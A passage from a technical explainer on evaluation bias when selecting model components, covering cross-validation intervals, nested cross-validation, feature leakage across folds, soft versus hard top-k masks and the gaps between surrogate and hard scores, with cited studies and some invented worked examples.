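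A cross-fitted score that is right on average can still be far off in a particular case, and the usual error bars understate how far. They extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, with the standard error calculated as the standard deviation of the five fold scores divided by √5. The engineer's fold scores have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the interval runs from 65.2% to 74.8%.

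Dividing by √5 assumes five independent results. But any two of the engineer's training sets share 240 of their 320 questions, so the five selectors resemble one another and tend to be good or bad together. The fold scores don't show how much a whole new set of 400 questions would change the outcome. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can estimate this variance without bias for every kind of data. Nadeau and Bengio had proposed an approximate correction in 2003. It replaces 1/k in the variance, where k is the number of folds, with

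1/k + (test size / training size).

For the engineer this changes 0.20 to 0.20 + 80/320 = 0.45, which makes the interval one and a half times as wide.

Roth checked how often such intervals are right. For each of about 1,800 data sets, Roth put half of the rows aside to measure a model's true AUC, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and recorded whether the interval contained the true value. The usual recipe, with a nominal coverage of 95%, succeeded 55% of the time. A second run compared several recipes, repeating the cross-validation three times for each data set:

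| Recipe for a 95% interval | Engineer's interval | Coverage, logistic regression | Coverage, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation / √5, times 1.96 | 65.2% to 74.8% | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| The same, with 2.78 for five folds | 63.2% to 76.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau–Bengio correction | 62.8% to 77.2% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Standard deviation, not divided by √5 | 59.3% to 80.7% | 87.4% | 86.5% |

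Roth recommends the last recipe, which has no exact justification but comes closest to 95%.

The 55% coverage probably makes cross-validation look worse than it is. Roth's "true" AUC came from the same number of rows as the cross-validated one, so it was about as noisy. By a rough calculation, the usual interval would have contained it only about 76% of the time even with five fully independent folds. Overlapping folds and other causes would account for the remaining shortfall of about 20 points. In simulations, Bates and colleagues found that the usual intervals miss the truth two to three times as often as they should. Their remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but its inner loop measures the error of the estimate instead of choosing settings. It brought the coverage close to the nominal level.

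### When nesting is worth its cost

Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation. Barnard gives the number of fits in the inner search as the number of outer folds times the number of inner folds times the number of settings, so the engineer needs 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 fits, against 100 for flat cross-validation. Barnard also cites work by Vabalas and colleagues on small samples, in which nesting removed the inflation but made the estimates more variable. They found the inflation worst with a few hundred examples or fewer, which is close to the engineer's situation.

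Wainer and Cawley argue that the extra computation of nested cross-validation is often unnecessary for someone who only wants to pick a good method. They randomly split each of 115 two-class data sets in half, six times. On one half they chose among classification algorithms by flat and by nested cross-validation, and on the other half they measured the accuracy of the chosen algorithms. With the three strongest algorithms as candidates, both procedures picked the same one in 71% of cases, compared with 33% for random choice. With all 12 candidates they agreed in 62% of cases, compared with 8% for random choice. On data sets with at least 2,000 rows, agreement rose to 80% with three candidates and 71% with 12.

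Where the two methods disagreed, the accuracy of their choices usually differed by less than the error of the nested estimate. This standard is lenient on small data sets, where that error is large. Even so, always using random forests, the best algorithm on average, lost clearly more accuracy than the standard allowed, so the comparison was sensitive enough to detect a bad shortcut.

Wainer and Cawley state two limits to their argument. They tested algorithms with one to three settings each, and they are less confident about methods with many more, where Cawley and Talbot had found that tuning fits the noise. Their result also doesn't help a researcher who wants to prove that one algorithm beats another. Gradient boosting ranked first of the 12 algorithms under flat cross-validation and third under nested cross-validation. It had the most settings to tune, so it may have gained most from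 the bias.

The engineer can therefore use flat cross-validation to choose between three selectors with one setting each, though the winning score is still too high to report. Testing the winner on the locked-away questions gives a fair score with almost no extra computing. Flat cross-validation is most likely to pick the wrong method when it compares a learned selector with many settings to a plain ranking with none, and the 500 fits are worth running in that case.

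## Which features must be recomputed inside each fold?

The engineer must recompute inside each fold every feature that uses the answers or scores of held-out questions. A correct split does not prevent leakage if the selector's inputs include a number calculated earlier from all 400 questions.

### How the leak gets in

The most natural feature of a component is its measured effect on the metric, meaning how much the score drops when that component alone is off. For component *j*,

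f(j) = the average of u(all 200; x) − u(all but j; x) over the 400 questions.

Suppose the engineer calculates these 200 effects, saves them, and then cross-fits the selector, which ranks the components from their saved effects. For fold 1, the selector is fitted on only the other 320 questions, but each saved effect was calculated partly from the 80 questions in fold 1. Say that switching off either component A or component B loses eight right answers on the 320 training questions. On the 80 held-out questions, switching off A happens to lose four more, while switching off B happens to gain one. The saved effects are therefore 12/400 = 3.0 points for A and 7/400 = 1.75 points for B. The selector prefers A only because of chance results on the held-out questions, and the engineer then scores A on those same questions.

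If the saved effect is the selector's only input, cross-fitting does nothing. The selector picks the same ten components in all five folds, and the five fold scores add up to the score of those ten on the 400 questions used to choose them.

The remedy is a fold-local feature, which the engineer recomputes for each split using only the training folds. When fold 1 is held out, f(j) is the average over the other 320 questions. A and B then both have an effect of 8/320 = 2.5 points, so luck on the held-out questions no longer makes their effects differ. Repeating this for every fold gives five sets of 200 effects.

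*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) gives the general procedure. The researcher learns any transformation of the data from the training set, fits the model on the transformed training set, and applies both unchanged to the held-out set. To standardise a measurement, for example, the researcher subtracts the training mean and divides by the training standard deviation, even for held-out records.

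### Sorting the features

What the engineer has to do depends on which held-out information goes into the calculation.

| The calculation uses | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out answers or scores | Effect on the metric; correlation between a component's activity and the right answers; output of a model trained on the answers | Recompute in every fold |
| Held-out inputs only | A component's average activity, or how much its activity varies from question to question | Recompute by default, though the error is often small |
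| Neither | A component's position in the network; the size of its weights; its effect on a separate set of questions | Compute once |

The top row includes scores because some metrics need no answer key. If U measured how often the cut-down system agrees with the full one, the engineer could calculate a component's effect without knowing any right answers, but the effect would still pass information from the held-out scores to the selector. The bottom row assumes that the system did not train on the 400 questions. Similarly, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, allow a feature extractor to be reused only if its makers fixed it independently of the current labels.

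### What happens when researchers select on all the data

In most studies of this leak, researchers choose among features, as the engineer chooses among components, and the leak comes through the score used to rank the features.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, examined rules that classify tissue samples from the activity of a few genes. On two published data sets, such rules appeared to have a cross-validated error of zero, but the test samples had helped to choose the genes. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the selection within each round of cross-validation, the error was no longer zero. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* distinguishes this mistake from a milder one, in which researchers rank the genes on the training data but use the validation data to decide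 how many to keep.

Baygin and colleagues illustrate the leak with a hypothetical teaching example of 60 cases with random labels and 10,000 noise features. Ranking the features on all 60 cases before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while ranking them inside the training folds gives 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They set the counts of right and wrong predictions by hand, so neither accuracy was measured.

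A rough calculation shows that the higher figure is realistic. With 60 cases, the correlation between a noise feature and the labels is typically about 0.13 from zero, but the ten strongest of 10,000 will average about 0.44. Each of those ten separates the two classes by about one standard deviation. Their sum separates the classes by about three, which is enough to classify 94% of the cases correctly. As with the voxels in the brain-imaging demonstration, splitting the data after selecting the features does not help.

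Measurements on real data show effects nearly as large. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) used blood samples from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without, with 22,277 gene-activity readings per sample. They ranked the readings by how strongly each differed between patients and controls, kept the top 50, and trained a linear classifier. Ranking on all 59 people gave an AUC of 0.998, while ranking inside the training folds gave 0.711. The 95% interval for the difference was wide, from 0.10 to 0.48, because there were so few people. A random forest showed a similar drop, from 0.963 to 0.747.

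Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, predicted three traits from the strength of connections between brain regions, using the 5% of connections most related to each trait. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values. In a data set of 424 to 605 young people, depending on the trait, selecting the connections on everyone had these effects:

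| Trait | Selection inside the folds | Selection on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Matrix reasoning (a puzzle test) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With the leak, attention problems seemed as predictable as reasoning, although the clean analysis could not predict them at all. Across four data sets, the leak raised the correlation by 0.03 to 0.52, with the smallest increase in the largest data set, which had nearly 8,000 participants. The leak also changed the models' weights, which had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.72 with those of the clean models, so a scientist using the leaky models to identify the important connections would have been misled too.

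The problem also affects radiomics, a field that extracts hundreds or thousands of measurements from each medical scan and looks for the ones that predict disease. In *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, Demircioğlu (2021) trained over 50,000 models on ten public data sets and compared the best model from each procedure. Selecting features before cross-validation gave a higher AUC on all ten, by between 0.02 and 0.149. The largest gap, 0.770 against 0.621, came from a data set of 183 lung-cancer patients with about 1,000 measurements each. Both figures are the best of many models, so even 0.621 is probably a little high. The gap tended to be larger when there were fewer patients per measurement (a correlation of −0.72). In a later summary, *Measuring bias when using cross-validation in radiomics*, Demircioğlu estimated that 10% to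 15% of radiomics studies that rely on cross-validation alone make this mistake.

### When the leak is large

On ordinary tabular data, the same mistake inflates the AUC much less. Roth chose features by how well a model performed with them, before splitting the data. On 72 data sets with fewer features than rows, this added 0.001 to the AUC on average. On 49 data sets with more than one feature for every ten rows, it added 0.018, and up to 0.10 where there were about as many features as rows.

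Most of the contrast comes from the number of candidate features and the number of cases. Among *p* noise features and *n* cases, the strongest chance correlation is roughly m(2p)/√n, where m is the expected maximum from the best-of-K calculation and the 2 allows for negative correlations. This is about 0.05 for Roth's median data set, which has 18 features and 1,901 rows, and about 0.5 for the Parkinson's data. A selector that uses all the data therefore has much more to exploit in the Parkinson's data than in the median data set, where it can find almost nothing.

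The strength of the real signal also affects how much leakage inflates the score. Age is so clearly related to brain connections that chance correlations add little to the prediction. Where there is no real signal, as with attention problems, every selected connection is there by chance.

The engineer's case is closer to the medical studies. With 200 candidates and 400 questions, there are five candidates for every ten questions, well above the level at which Roth's effects became noticeable. Suppose switching off any one component changes the result on 5% of questions, but no component has a real effect on average. Each measured effect then has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the ten components with the largest measured effects would appear to add a little over two points each, purely by chance.

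Another of Roth's experiments tested target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a town, with the average label of the rows in that category. The engineer's f(j) is very similar, because it is also an average that depends on the answers. Computing target encodings on all rows, including the test rows, raised the AUC by 0.021 on average over 1,208 data sets, and raised it on 80% of them. Replacing the categories with arbitrary numbers, which uses no labels, raised it by only 0.0006.

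### Features that use only the inputs

Many researchers treat a calculation as safe if it uses no labels. Moscovich and Rosset quote a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, which allows keeping the 1,000 features with the highest variance before cross-validation starts. They also reviewed 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated prediction and found that seven had done some label-free preprocessing on the whole data set.

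The resulting error can go in either direction. In one simulation, Moscovich and Rosset filtered features by variance over all the records and then fitted a linear regression, and the cross-validated error came out too high. A filter applied to all the records favours features in which a held-out record happens to have an extreme value, and predictions for extreme values tend to be worse. With 100 features and 20 to 25 training records, the model looked worse in cross-validation than always guessing zero, so a researcher relying on that result would have rejected the model, even though it did better than guessing zero on new data.

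Their second example makes a model look too good. Records fall into 20 equally common categories, each with its own typical value, and the researcher lumps together as "rare" any category with fewer than two records. The model predicts the overall average for rare categories and the exact value for the rest. With 20 training records and one held-out record, their formula gives a cross-validated squared error of 0.36, while the true error on new records is 0.72. The held-out record counts towards its own category, so that category needs only one training record to avoid being labelled rare, while a new record's category needs two records already in the data.

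Moscovich and Rosset found that the size and even the direction of this error can depend on the noise in the data and the size of the held-out set. In a simplified version of the variance example, the error approaches zero as the number of records *n* grows, but increases in proportion to *p*/*n* as the number of features *p* grows.

That pattern fits Roth's results, because the median table has about 100 rows per feature. Normalising on all the data changed the AUC by 0.005 at 50 rows and by almost nothing from 200 rows upwards. When Roth scaled, encoded and compressed the features on all the data in one chain, the AUC was 0.007 lower than with clean processing. Rosenblatt and colleagues also found a leak that lowered scores. The correlation fell by 0.02 to 0.09 when they removed the influence of nuisance variables using everyone's data instead of the training folds alone. Baygin and colleagues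 report a normalisation gap of 5.8 percentage points, but they set those counts by hand too and chose batches of data that differed sharply from one another, so Roth's measurements are the better guide to ordinary tables.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis concluded that variance filtering on all the data causes no inflation. Their AUC was 0.502 with the filter applied to everyone and 0.518 with the filter inside the folds. The test is weak because the linear classifier was at chance either way. With 1,000 readings, its penalty had shrunk every weight to zero, so it gave everyone the same prediction and could not benefit from a leak. The random forest did learn from variance-filtered readings, with an AUC of 0.844, but they compared the two versions of the filter only for the linear classifier.

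A component's average activity over 400 questions will probably cause the engineer little trouble. Recomputing it in each fold is still the better default, because it takes almost no extra work and the direction of any error is hard to predict.

### Selectors with two stages

A fold-local feature does not inflate the held-out score, because the 80 held-out questions play no part in computing it or fitting the selector, but it can still make the selector worse. The engineer measures each component's effect on 320 questions and fits the selector's weights on the same 320. A component that did well on those questions by luck has a high measured effect and also does well when the selector includes it. The measured effect therefore looks more reliable than it is, and the selector gives it too much weight.

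The same difficulty arises in stacking, where a second model learns to combine the predictions of several first-stage models. If the second model trains on predictions for records that the first-stage models have already fitted, it will favour whichever of them memorised the most. The standard solution is to train it on out-of-fold predictions, each of which comes from a first-stage model that did not train on that record. The engineer can treat the measured effects in the same way:

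1. Divide the 320 training questions into five parts of 64.
2. For each part, measure the components' effects on the other 256 questions.
3. Fit the selector's weights, pairing the results on each part with the effects from step 2.
4. Recompute the effects on all 320 questions and let the fitted selector choose its ten components from those.

Stacking with out-of-fold predictions gave slightly lower scores than the clean comparison, by about a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences between data sets. Roth had predicted that it would still inflate scores, but on this evidence the technique is safe.

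### What recomputing costs

For the engineer's main feature, recomputing costs almost nothing. Measuring the effects takes 80,000 runs of the system with one component off (200 components on 400 questions) and 400 runs with everything on. If the engineer saves the result of every run, and not just the 200 averages, leaving out a fold only requires some arithmetic:

fold-local effect = (400 × f(j) − 80 × the average effect on the fold) / 320.

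For component A, this gives (12 − 4)/320 = 2.5 points, as before. However, the selector must not be able to read the saved table, and each fold should receive only its own averages.

Features that come from training take more compute. If one of the selector's inputs is the accuracy of a small model that predicts the right answers from a component's activity, the engineer has to retrain that model for each training set. Nested cross-validation fits the selector 500 times and refits it once for each outer fold, but these fits use only 30 different training sets, six for each outer fold (five inner and one outer). If the 20 settings affect only the selector, the engineer can compute the features 30 times and reuse them.

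The search over settings can account for most of the computation. Baygin and colleagues work through an example with five settings of four values each, or 1,024 combinations. With ten outer and five inner folds, the search needs 51,210 fits. Trying 100 random combinations instead cuts this to 5,010 but may miss a good one. Using three inner folds instead of five cuts the original number to 30,730 but makes the comparisons noisier. Either shortcut is legitimate as long as the outer folds are not used to decide which combinations to drop.

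Demircioğlu (2026) reports in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics* that radiomics researchers rarely use nested cross-validation because of the computation it requires. An engineer without enough compute for it can use a single split instead, computing every feature once from 300 questions and scoring on the other 100.

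## What does the gap between the surrogate and the hard objective show?

The gap shows how much of a selector's training score depends on leaving components partly on, which the finished system cannot do. Gradient descent usually needs components to be partly on, so a learned selector can score 0.82 in training with all 200 in that state. The engineer will keep ten components and switch off the rest, and that system may score much lower on the same questions.

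### Why an exact choice blocks the gradient

Gradient descent adjusts the parameters in small steps that improve the objective. Suppose the selector gives the tenth-ranked component a score of 2.31 and the eleventh 2.27. Raising the eleventh score by 0.01 leaves the same ten components on, so the system gives the same answers and the slope is zero. Raising it by 0.05 swaps the two components, and the result jumps. *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (Vivier-Ardisson, Parmentier and colleagues, 2026) calls such a choice piecewise constant, with a derivative that is either zero or undefined. Gradient descent therefore gets no information about which components to promote.

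Researchers have three common ways round this. We can compare them using a selector that must keep two of four components, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exact choice is the mask 1, 1, 0, 0, where 1 means on and 0 means off.

The sigmoid top-*k* mask replaces the ones and zeros with fractions:

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), with c set so that all the αᵢ add up to k.

Here sᵢ is the score of component i, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In the example c is −0.5 and the mask is 0.82, 0.62, 0.38, 0.18. In circuit discovery, a component at 0.62 passes on a blend of 62% of its normal value and 38% of its value on the altered input. Raising any score now changes the blend a little, so training has a gradient to follow. But 0.56 of the two available places goes to components that the final selection will drop. Multiplying all four scores by ten gives a mask of about 1.00, 0.99, 0.01, 0.00.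 This is close to the exact choice, but it barely changes with the scores, so the gradient nearly vanishes again. Some methods start with a soft mask and sharpen it gradually during training.

Gumbel top-*k* sampling adds random noise to the scores and keeps the *k* highest totals:

s̃ᵢ = sᵢ + gᵢ, with gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ) and uᵢ a random number between 0 and 1.

This is equivalent to drawing the components one at a time without replacement, each with probability proportional to e raised to its score. In the example, it draws the top two components about 63% of the time, so training also tries other pairs. Each draw is still a discrete choice that provides no gradient, so the method must get one from a soft mask computed from the noisy scores or from the estimator described next.

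The straight-through estimator uses the exact choice to run the system and a soft one to compute the gradient:

m̃ᵢ = mᵢ + σ(sᵢ) − stop(σ(sᵢ)).

Here mᵢ is 1 for the top *k* components and 0 for the others, and "stop" makes the software treat the value inside it as a constant. The last two terms cancel when the system runs, so each component is fully on or fully off. Only the middle term contributes to the gradient. The gradient is therefore that of a different function from the one that produced the score, so following it does not guarantee an improvement.

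Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used this estimator to find attention heads that affect whether a language model reports a change the researchers made to its internal activations. Each mask selected exactly 32 heads. They trained the masks on one set of trials, chose that number on a separate validation set, and measured the effect on held-out trials.

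A smoother mask can also become exact without this substitution. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues start from a calculation that finds the best set by deciding whether to keep or skip each item in turn, and they smooth each decision by adding a penalty. With the most common penalty, based on Shannon entropy, no item's mask value ever reaches exactly 0 or 1. With a quadratic penalty, the mask equals the hard choice if the penalty is weak enough and there is a single best set. The relaxation gap is then zero, but the mask's gradient is zero too.

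### Training for every size at once

Matryoshka Attribution, the method of Arora and colleagues, shows how a soft mask in training and a hard mask in scoring fit together. It learns one score for each internal part of a language model. For the engineer's 200 components, it would work as follows:

1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Draw a budget *k* at random from 1 to 199.
3. Draw a training question, together with an altered version that has a different answer.
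4. Find the c that makes the sigmoid top-*k* mask add up to *k*.
5. Run the system with every component blended according to its mask value.
6. Measure the margin of the right answer over the wrong one, and adjust all 200 scores by gradient descent to raise it.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop after a few thousand rounds.

At the start, every component has the same mask value, which is 0.05 when *k* is 10. As the scores spread out, the mask values of the components that matter move towards 1. After training, the engineer keeps the ten highest-scoring components whole and replaces the others entirely.

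The method is named after Russian dolls because its random budget leads to nested sets of components. The top ten always include the top five, so a single training run produces a ranking that works for every size. Earlier methods for learning masks penalise the number of parts kept and need a new run for each size. In the comparison by Arora and colleagues, sweeping over sizes with those methods took about 50 times as much compute.

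Scoring uses hard masks at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the parts to all of them, and takes the area under the faithfulness curve. The results that put the method at the top of the benchmark's leaderboard therefore include no gain from fractional mask values.

The random budget also affects how the engineer should measure the relaxation gap. The average training score covers budgets from 1 to 199, most of which are much larger than ten and easier to score well on. A budget of exactly ten comes up only once in 199 rounds on average. The engineer has to compute the soft score at *k* = 10 separately, or the comparison will mix the effect of fractions with the effect of size. When Arora and colleagues drew the budget on a logarithmic scale, which favours small sets, the method did better at finding small circuits and worse on the benchmark's main score. With that scale, about half of the engineer's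 rounds would use budgets of ten or fewer, instead of one in twenty.

### Splitting the drop in two

Suppose the engineer trains on 300 questions, holds out the other 100, and measures the share of right answers three times. These figures are invented:

| Measurement at *k* = 10 | Score |
|---|---|
| Soft mask, training questions | 0.82 |
| Ten whole components, training questions | 0.74 |
| The same ten components, held-out questions | 0.66 |

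The relaxation gap is 0.82 − 0.74 = 0.08, and the generalisation gap is 0.74 − 0.66 = 0.08. Reporting the soft training score would overstate the result by 0.16, the sum of the two gaps, and reporting the hard training score would overstate it by 0.08.

All three scores must be in the same units. Training may use the margin of the right answer over the wrong one, and subtracting a share of right answers from a margin gives a meaningless number. The engineer therefore also measures the share of right answers when the system runs with the soft mask.

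The two gaps call for different remedies. The following combinations, also invented, cover the main cases:

| Soft training | Hard training | Hard held-out | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.67 | Most of the loss comes from removing fractions | Sharpen the mask, or train with hard choices |
| 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.66 | The selector fitted luck in the training questions | Use more questions, fewer features or fewer settings |
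| 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | Neither problem is visible | Check for leaks and for flaws in the metric |
| 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | Training found a poor set | Try another surrogate or other features |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | The soft mask undersells the chosen set | Report the hard score and sharpen the mask |
| 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | Chance, or easier held-out questions | Repeat with other splits |

A negative relaxation gap, as in the fifth row, is common when the mask is spread thinly. The ten best components might each have a mask value of 0.6, with the remaining 4 of the mask's total of 10 shared among the other 190. At full strength, those ten may work better than the blend did. This does not inflate the reported score, but the surrogate was an unreliable guide for comparing sets during training, so a better set may exist.

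A negative generalisation gap is usually due to chance. On 100 questions, a score near 0.74 has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a held-out score four points above the training score is unremarkable. A small positive gap does not prove that the split is clean, because if some held-out questions leaked into training, the selector has fitted them too, which shrinks the gap.

Chance affects the relaxation gap less than the generalisation gap, because both of its scores come from the same 300 questions. If the soft mask is right and the hard choice wrong on 36 questions, and the reverse is true on 12, the relaxation gap is 24/300 = 8 points, with a standard error of 2.3. The generalisation gap compares scores on different questions and has a standard error of about 5.4 points, so a measured gap of 8 points could easily be far from the true gap. Averaging each gap over five folds makes both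 estimates less noisy.

The split also depends on the order of the measurements. If the soft mask scored 0.76 on the held-out questions, the engineer could go from 0.82 to 0.76 to 0.66 instead, and attribute 0.06 to generalisation and 0.10 to relaxation. The total drop would still be 0.16. The usual order, with the hard training score in the middle, has the advantage that its generalisation gap describes the ten whole components the engineer will use.

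### A case with a proved limit

For one type of problem, mathematics limits the difference between soft and hard scores in advance. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIRECTOR*, describe a system that chooses videos for the feed of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. It must fill *n* positions from *M* candidates without repeating any. The system gives every pair of position and candidate a similarity score, and in use it picks the assignment with the highest total. In training it spreads each position over several candidates and maximises the total plus μ times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the positions are spread. Pu and colleagues prove that

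0 ≤ hard total − soft total ≤ μ × n × ln M.

The lower limit holds because the total is a plain sum. A soft assignment is a weighted mixture of hard ones, so its total is the weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed the best of them. The upper limit holds because the soft assignment maximises the total plus μ times the entropy. A hard assignment has zero entropy, so its total can exceed the soft total by at most μ times the soft assignment's entropy. That entropy is at most *n* ln *M*, because each of the *n* positions spreads over at most *M* candidates and so has an entropy of at most ln *M*.

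With six positions and 120 candidates, as in one of the paper's data sets, the limit is 28.7 μ. A smaller μ brings the two totals closer but makes the training signal less smooth.

The proof assumes that the score is a sum over separate pairs, that the hard assignment is the best one for that score, and that the soft assignment is the exact optimum of its own problem. It covers only similarity scores. Pu and colleagues say that the real value of a list is not generally the sum of its items' values, because the items compete with and complement one another. The engineer's components interact too. A component that passes on another's output is useless when that other component is off, so the proof's limit does not apply to the share of right answers.

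Under these assumptions the soft score never exceeds the hard one, so the relaxation gap is never positive. The engineer's gap of +0.08 therefore means that at least one assumption fails. Either fractions of interacting components give a better result than any ten whole components can, or the ten components with the highest scores are not the best ten, or both.

### Soft and hard training on tissue slides

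A digital image of a tissue slide is so large that software cuts it into hundreds or thousands of tiles, and a classifier combines them into one diagnosis. In *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked how few tiles such a classifier needs. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a small selector to rank the tiles. They scored each ranking by revealing the tiles in order and counting how many it took for the classifier to give the right diagnosis with at least 90% confidence.

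They trained the selector in two ways on lung-cancer slides. The soft version multiplied each tile by a random fraction from a Gumbel-sigmoid gate, which adds noise to each item separately and does not fix how many items stay on. The hard version kept exactly 32 tiles, with the straight-through estimator supplying the gradient. These are the averages over three training runs:

| Ranking | Tiles needed | Slides that reached 90% confidence |
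|---|---|---|
| Read from the classifier itself | 7.33 | 91.7% |
| Selector trained with soft gates | 8.03 | 87.1% |
| Selector trained with hard choices | 3.21 | 90.1% |

The soft selector did worse than the ranking that required no training. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between fractional tiles in training and whole tiles in the test. The soft and hard versions used the same classifier and losses and most of the same settings, which supports this explanation. But the soft version also had a penalty to push its fractions towards 0 or 1, and only the hard version had a fixed number of tiles, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of fractions.

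The tile count is an average over only the slides that reached 90% confidence, so a lower count can only be judged alongside the share of slides that reached it. Removing the training term that rewards a correct diagnosis from the chosen tiles lowered the hard selector's count to 1.52, but the average then covered far fewer slides, because only 34% reached 90% confidence.

Training a selector on the hard objective also does not guarantee that its choices score well on other measures. When the classifier saw only 32 tiles per lung slide, each either included or left out with no fractions, its AUC was 0.954 with the selector's tiles and 0.969 with random tiles. The selector had learned to bring the classifier to high confidence with few tiles, which is a different goal from separating the two types of cancer across all slides.

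### A close surrogate can still train badly

A smooth surrogate for the metric can fail even when there are no fractions. AUC, for example, changes only when two records swap places in the ranking, so it has no useful gradient, and researchers often replace it with a surrogate based on pairs. For each pair of one positive and one negative record, let m be the positive record's score minus the negative record's. AUC is the share of pairs with m above 0. The hinge loss for each pair is max(0, 1 − m), and the squared hinge loss is the square of that.

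The hinge loss is much closer in form to AUC than cross-entropy is. Cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss for classifiers, penalises poor probabilities one record at a time, without regard to ranking. Yet *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on the hinge loss gave a lower test AUC than cross-entropy did on 10 of the 12 image and text tasks in its main comparison. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the average test AUC was 0.709 for the hinge loss and 0.860 for cross-entropy.

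Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to how each loss distributes its corrections. The hinge loss pushes equally hard on every pair that falls short of the target, however badly misordered. If the model starts out poorly, these pushes can largely cancel out, and serious errors remain. The squared hinge pushes hardest on the worst pairs, and it reached 0.869 on the same sentence task. Across the 12 tasks, it beat cross-entropy on six, by 0.008 to 0.021, and lost on the other six by less than 0.01. Training with cross-entropy first and then switching to the hinge loss raised the hinge result on the sentence task to 0.832.

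For the engineer, this is the fourth row of the table of combinations, where all three scores are low and close together. The problem doesn't show in either gap, because the training itself is at fault. The engineer would notice it only by comparing the hard score with the score of a selector trained another way or of a plain ranking.

### Training for a choice that nobody will make

A surrogate can also assume that a later step works perfectly. Zhang, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores*, studied software that picks an algorithm for each new problem in two stages. It first picks a family, such as tree-based methods, and then one algorithm within it. Researchers often score the first stage by how well the best algorithm in the chosen family performs, but in use a learned selector chooses the algorithm and is sometimes wrong.

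The oracle-assisted score was higher than the real one on all five benchmarks, by between 0.012 and about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. In four of ten comparisons with a one-stage baseline, the two-stage system won on the oracle-assisted score but lost in actual use. All four losses were smaller than 0.01, closer to ties than to clear defeats, but the apparent advantages of 0.02 to 0.05 had disappeared.

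The training target matters for the same reason. In an invented example, the best algorithm in family A scores 0.95 on a problem, but the second stage usually picks one that scores 0.75. Family B has a best score of 0.90 and a usual score of 0.85. Training on the oracle's score teaches the first stage to choose A, although B usually gives the better result. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the first stage on the usual result, estimated by cross-fitting. The gap shrank on all five benchmarks, and the real score rose on four. On the fifth, the gap shrank by 0.008 but the real score fell by 0.005, so a smaller gap does not always mean a better system.

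The same idea applies to choosing settings such as the sharpness of the mask. Comparing them in the inner folds by the hard score of ten whole components, rather than the soft score, favours settings that work in the form the engineer will use.

### How much protection the hard score gives

Scoring on the hard objective reliably removes one source of inflation. A selector that reaches 0.82 by running 40 components at a quarter of their strength gets no credit for that score, because the engineer scores ten components at full strength. The check needs only one more run of the system on each training question.

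We can learn much less about the selector from the size of the relaxation gap. The engineer could multiply all 200 scores by 1,000 after training, which would turn the soft mask into nearly exact ones and zeros. The ranking, the ten chosen components and their hard score would stay the same, but the gap would fall almost to zero. With the straight-through estimator, the gap is zero if training and scoring switch components off in the same way. Jung and colleagues note that their own selector did not quite meet this condition, because training multiplied the dropped tiles by zero, whereas the test removed them from the classifier's input.

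A small relaxation gap also does not rule out circularity. The same chance fit to the training questions can inflate both scores, and only held-out questions reveal this. Held-out questions do not reveal a flaw in the metric, because the surrogate imitates the metric and shares the flaw. Ten components that reach the right answers in a way the full system never uses could still score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80.

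## Can a score on new data still be inflated by the metric itself?

Yes. New questions take the luck out of a score, but a flaw in the metric distorts the score on new questions just as it did on the training questions. To see why folds cannot help, take the earlier formula for a measured score and split the true score in two. Write Q(S) for the quality that the researcher cares about, and b(S) for the amount by which the metric overrates the set S:

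U(S; D) = Q(S) + b(S) + luck(S, D).

Unlike the luck, the error b(S) does not depend on the questions D, so it is the same in every fold.

Suppose a scientist wants ten components that work as the full system does. Set X has a quality of 0.70, and the metric overrates it by 0.02, so with plenty of data it scores 0.72. Set Y has a quality of 0.62, but the metric overrates it by 0.12, so it scores 0.74. Training picks Y in all five folds, and the cross-fitted score comes out near 0.74, which is inflated by 0.12. Adding questions only makes this wrong choice more likely, because Y's small lead becomes easier to detect.

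### How a circuit can score above 1

In circuit discovery, for example, a circuit with a faithfulness of 1 recovers the network's whole margin in favour of the right answer, but faithfulness can exceed 1. Some parts of a network reduce this margin. A circuit that overwrites those parts and keeps the ones that increase the margin can have a larger margin than the whole network, and therefore a faithfulness above 1. Researchers call this overshoot.

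The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) plots faithfulness against circuit size. Arad and colleagues describe its two summaries of the resulting curve:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a flat line at 1. Zero is best.

If the sizes are p₁, p₂ and so on, with faithfulness f₁, f₂ and so on, then

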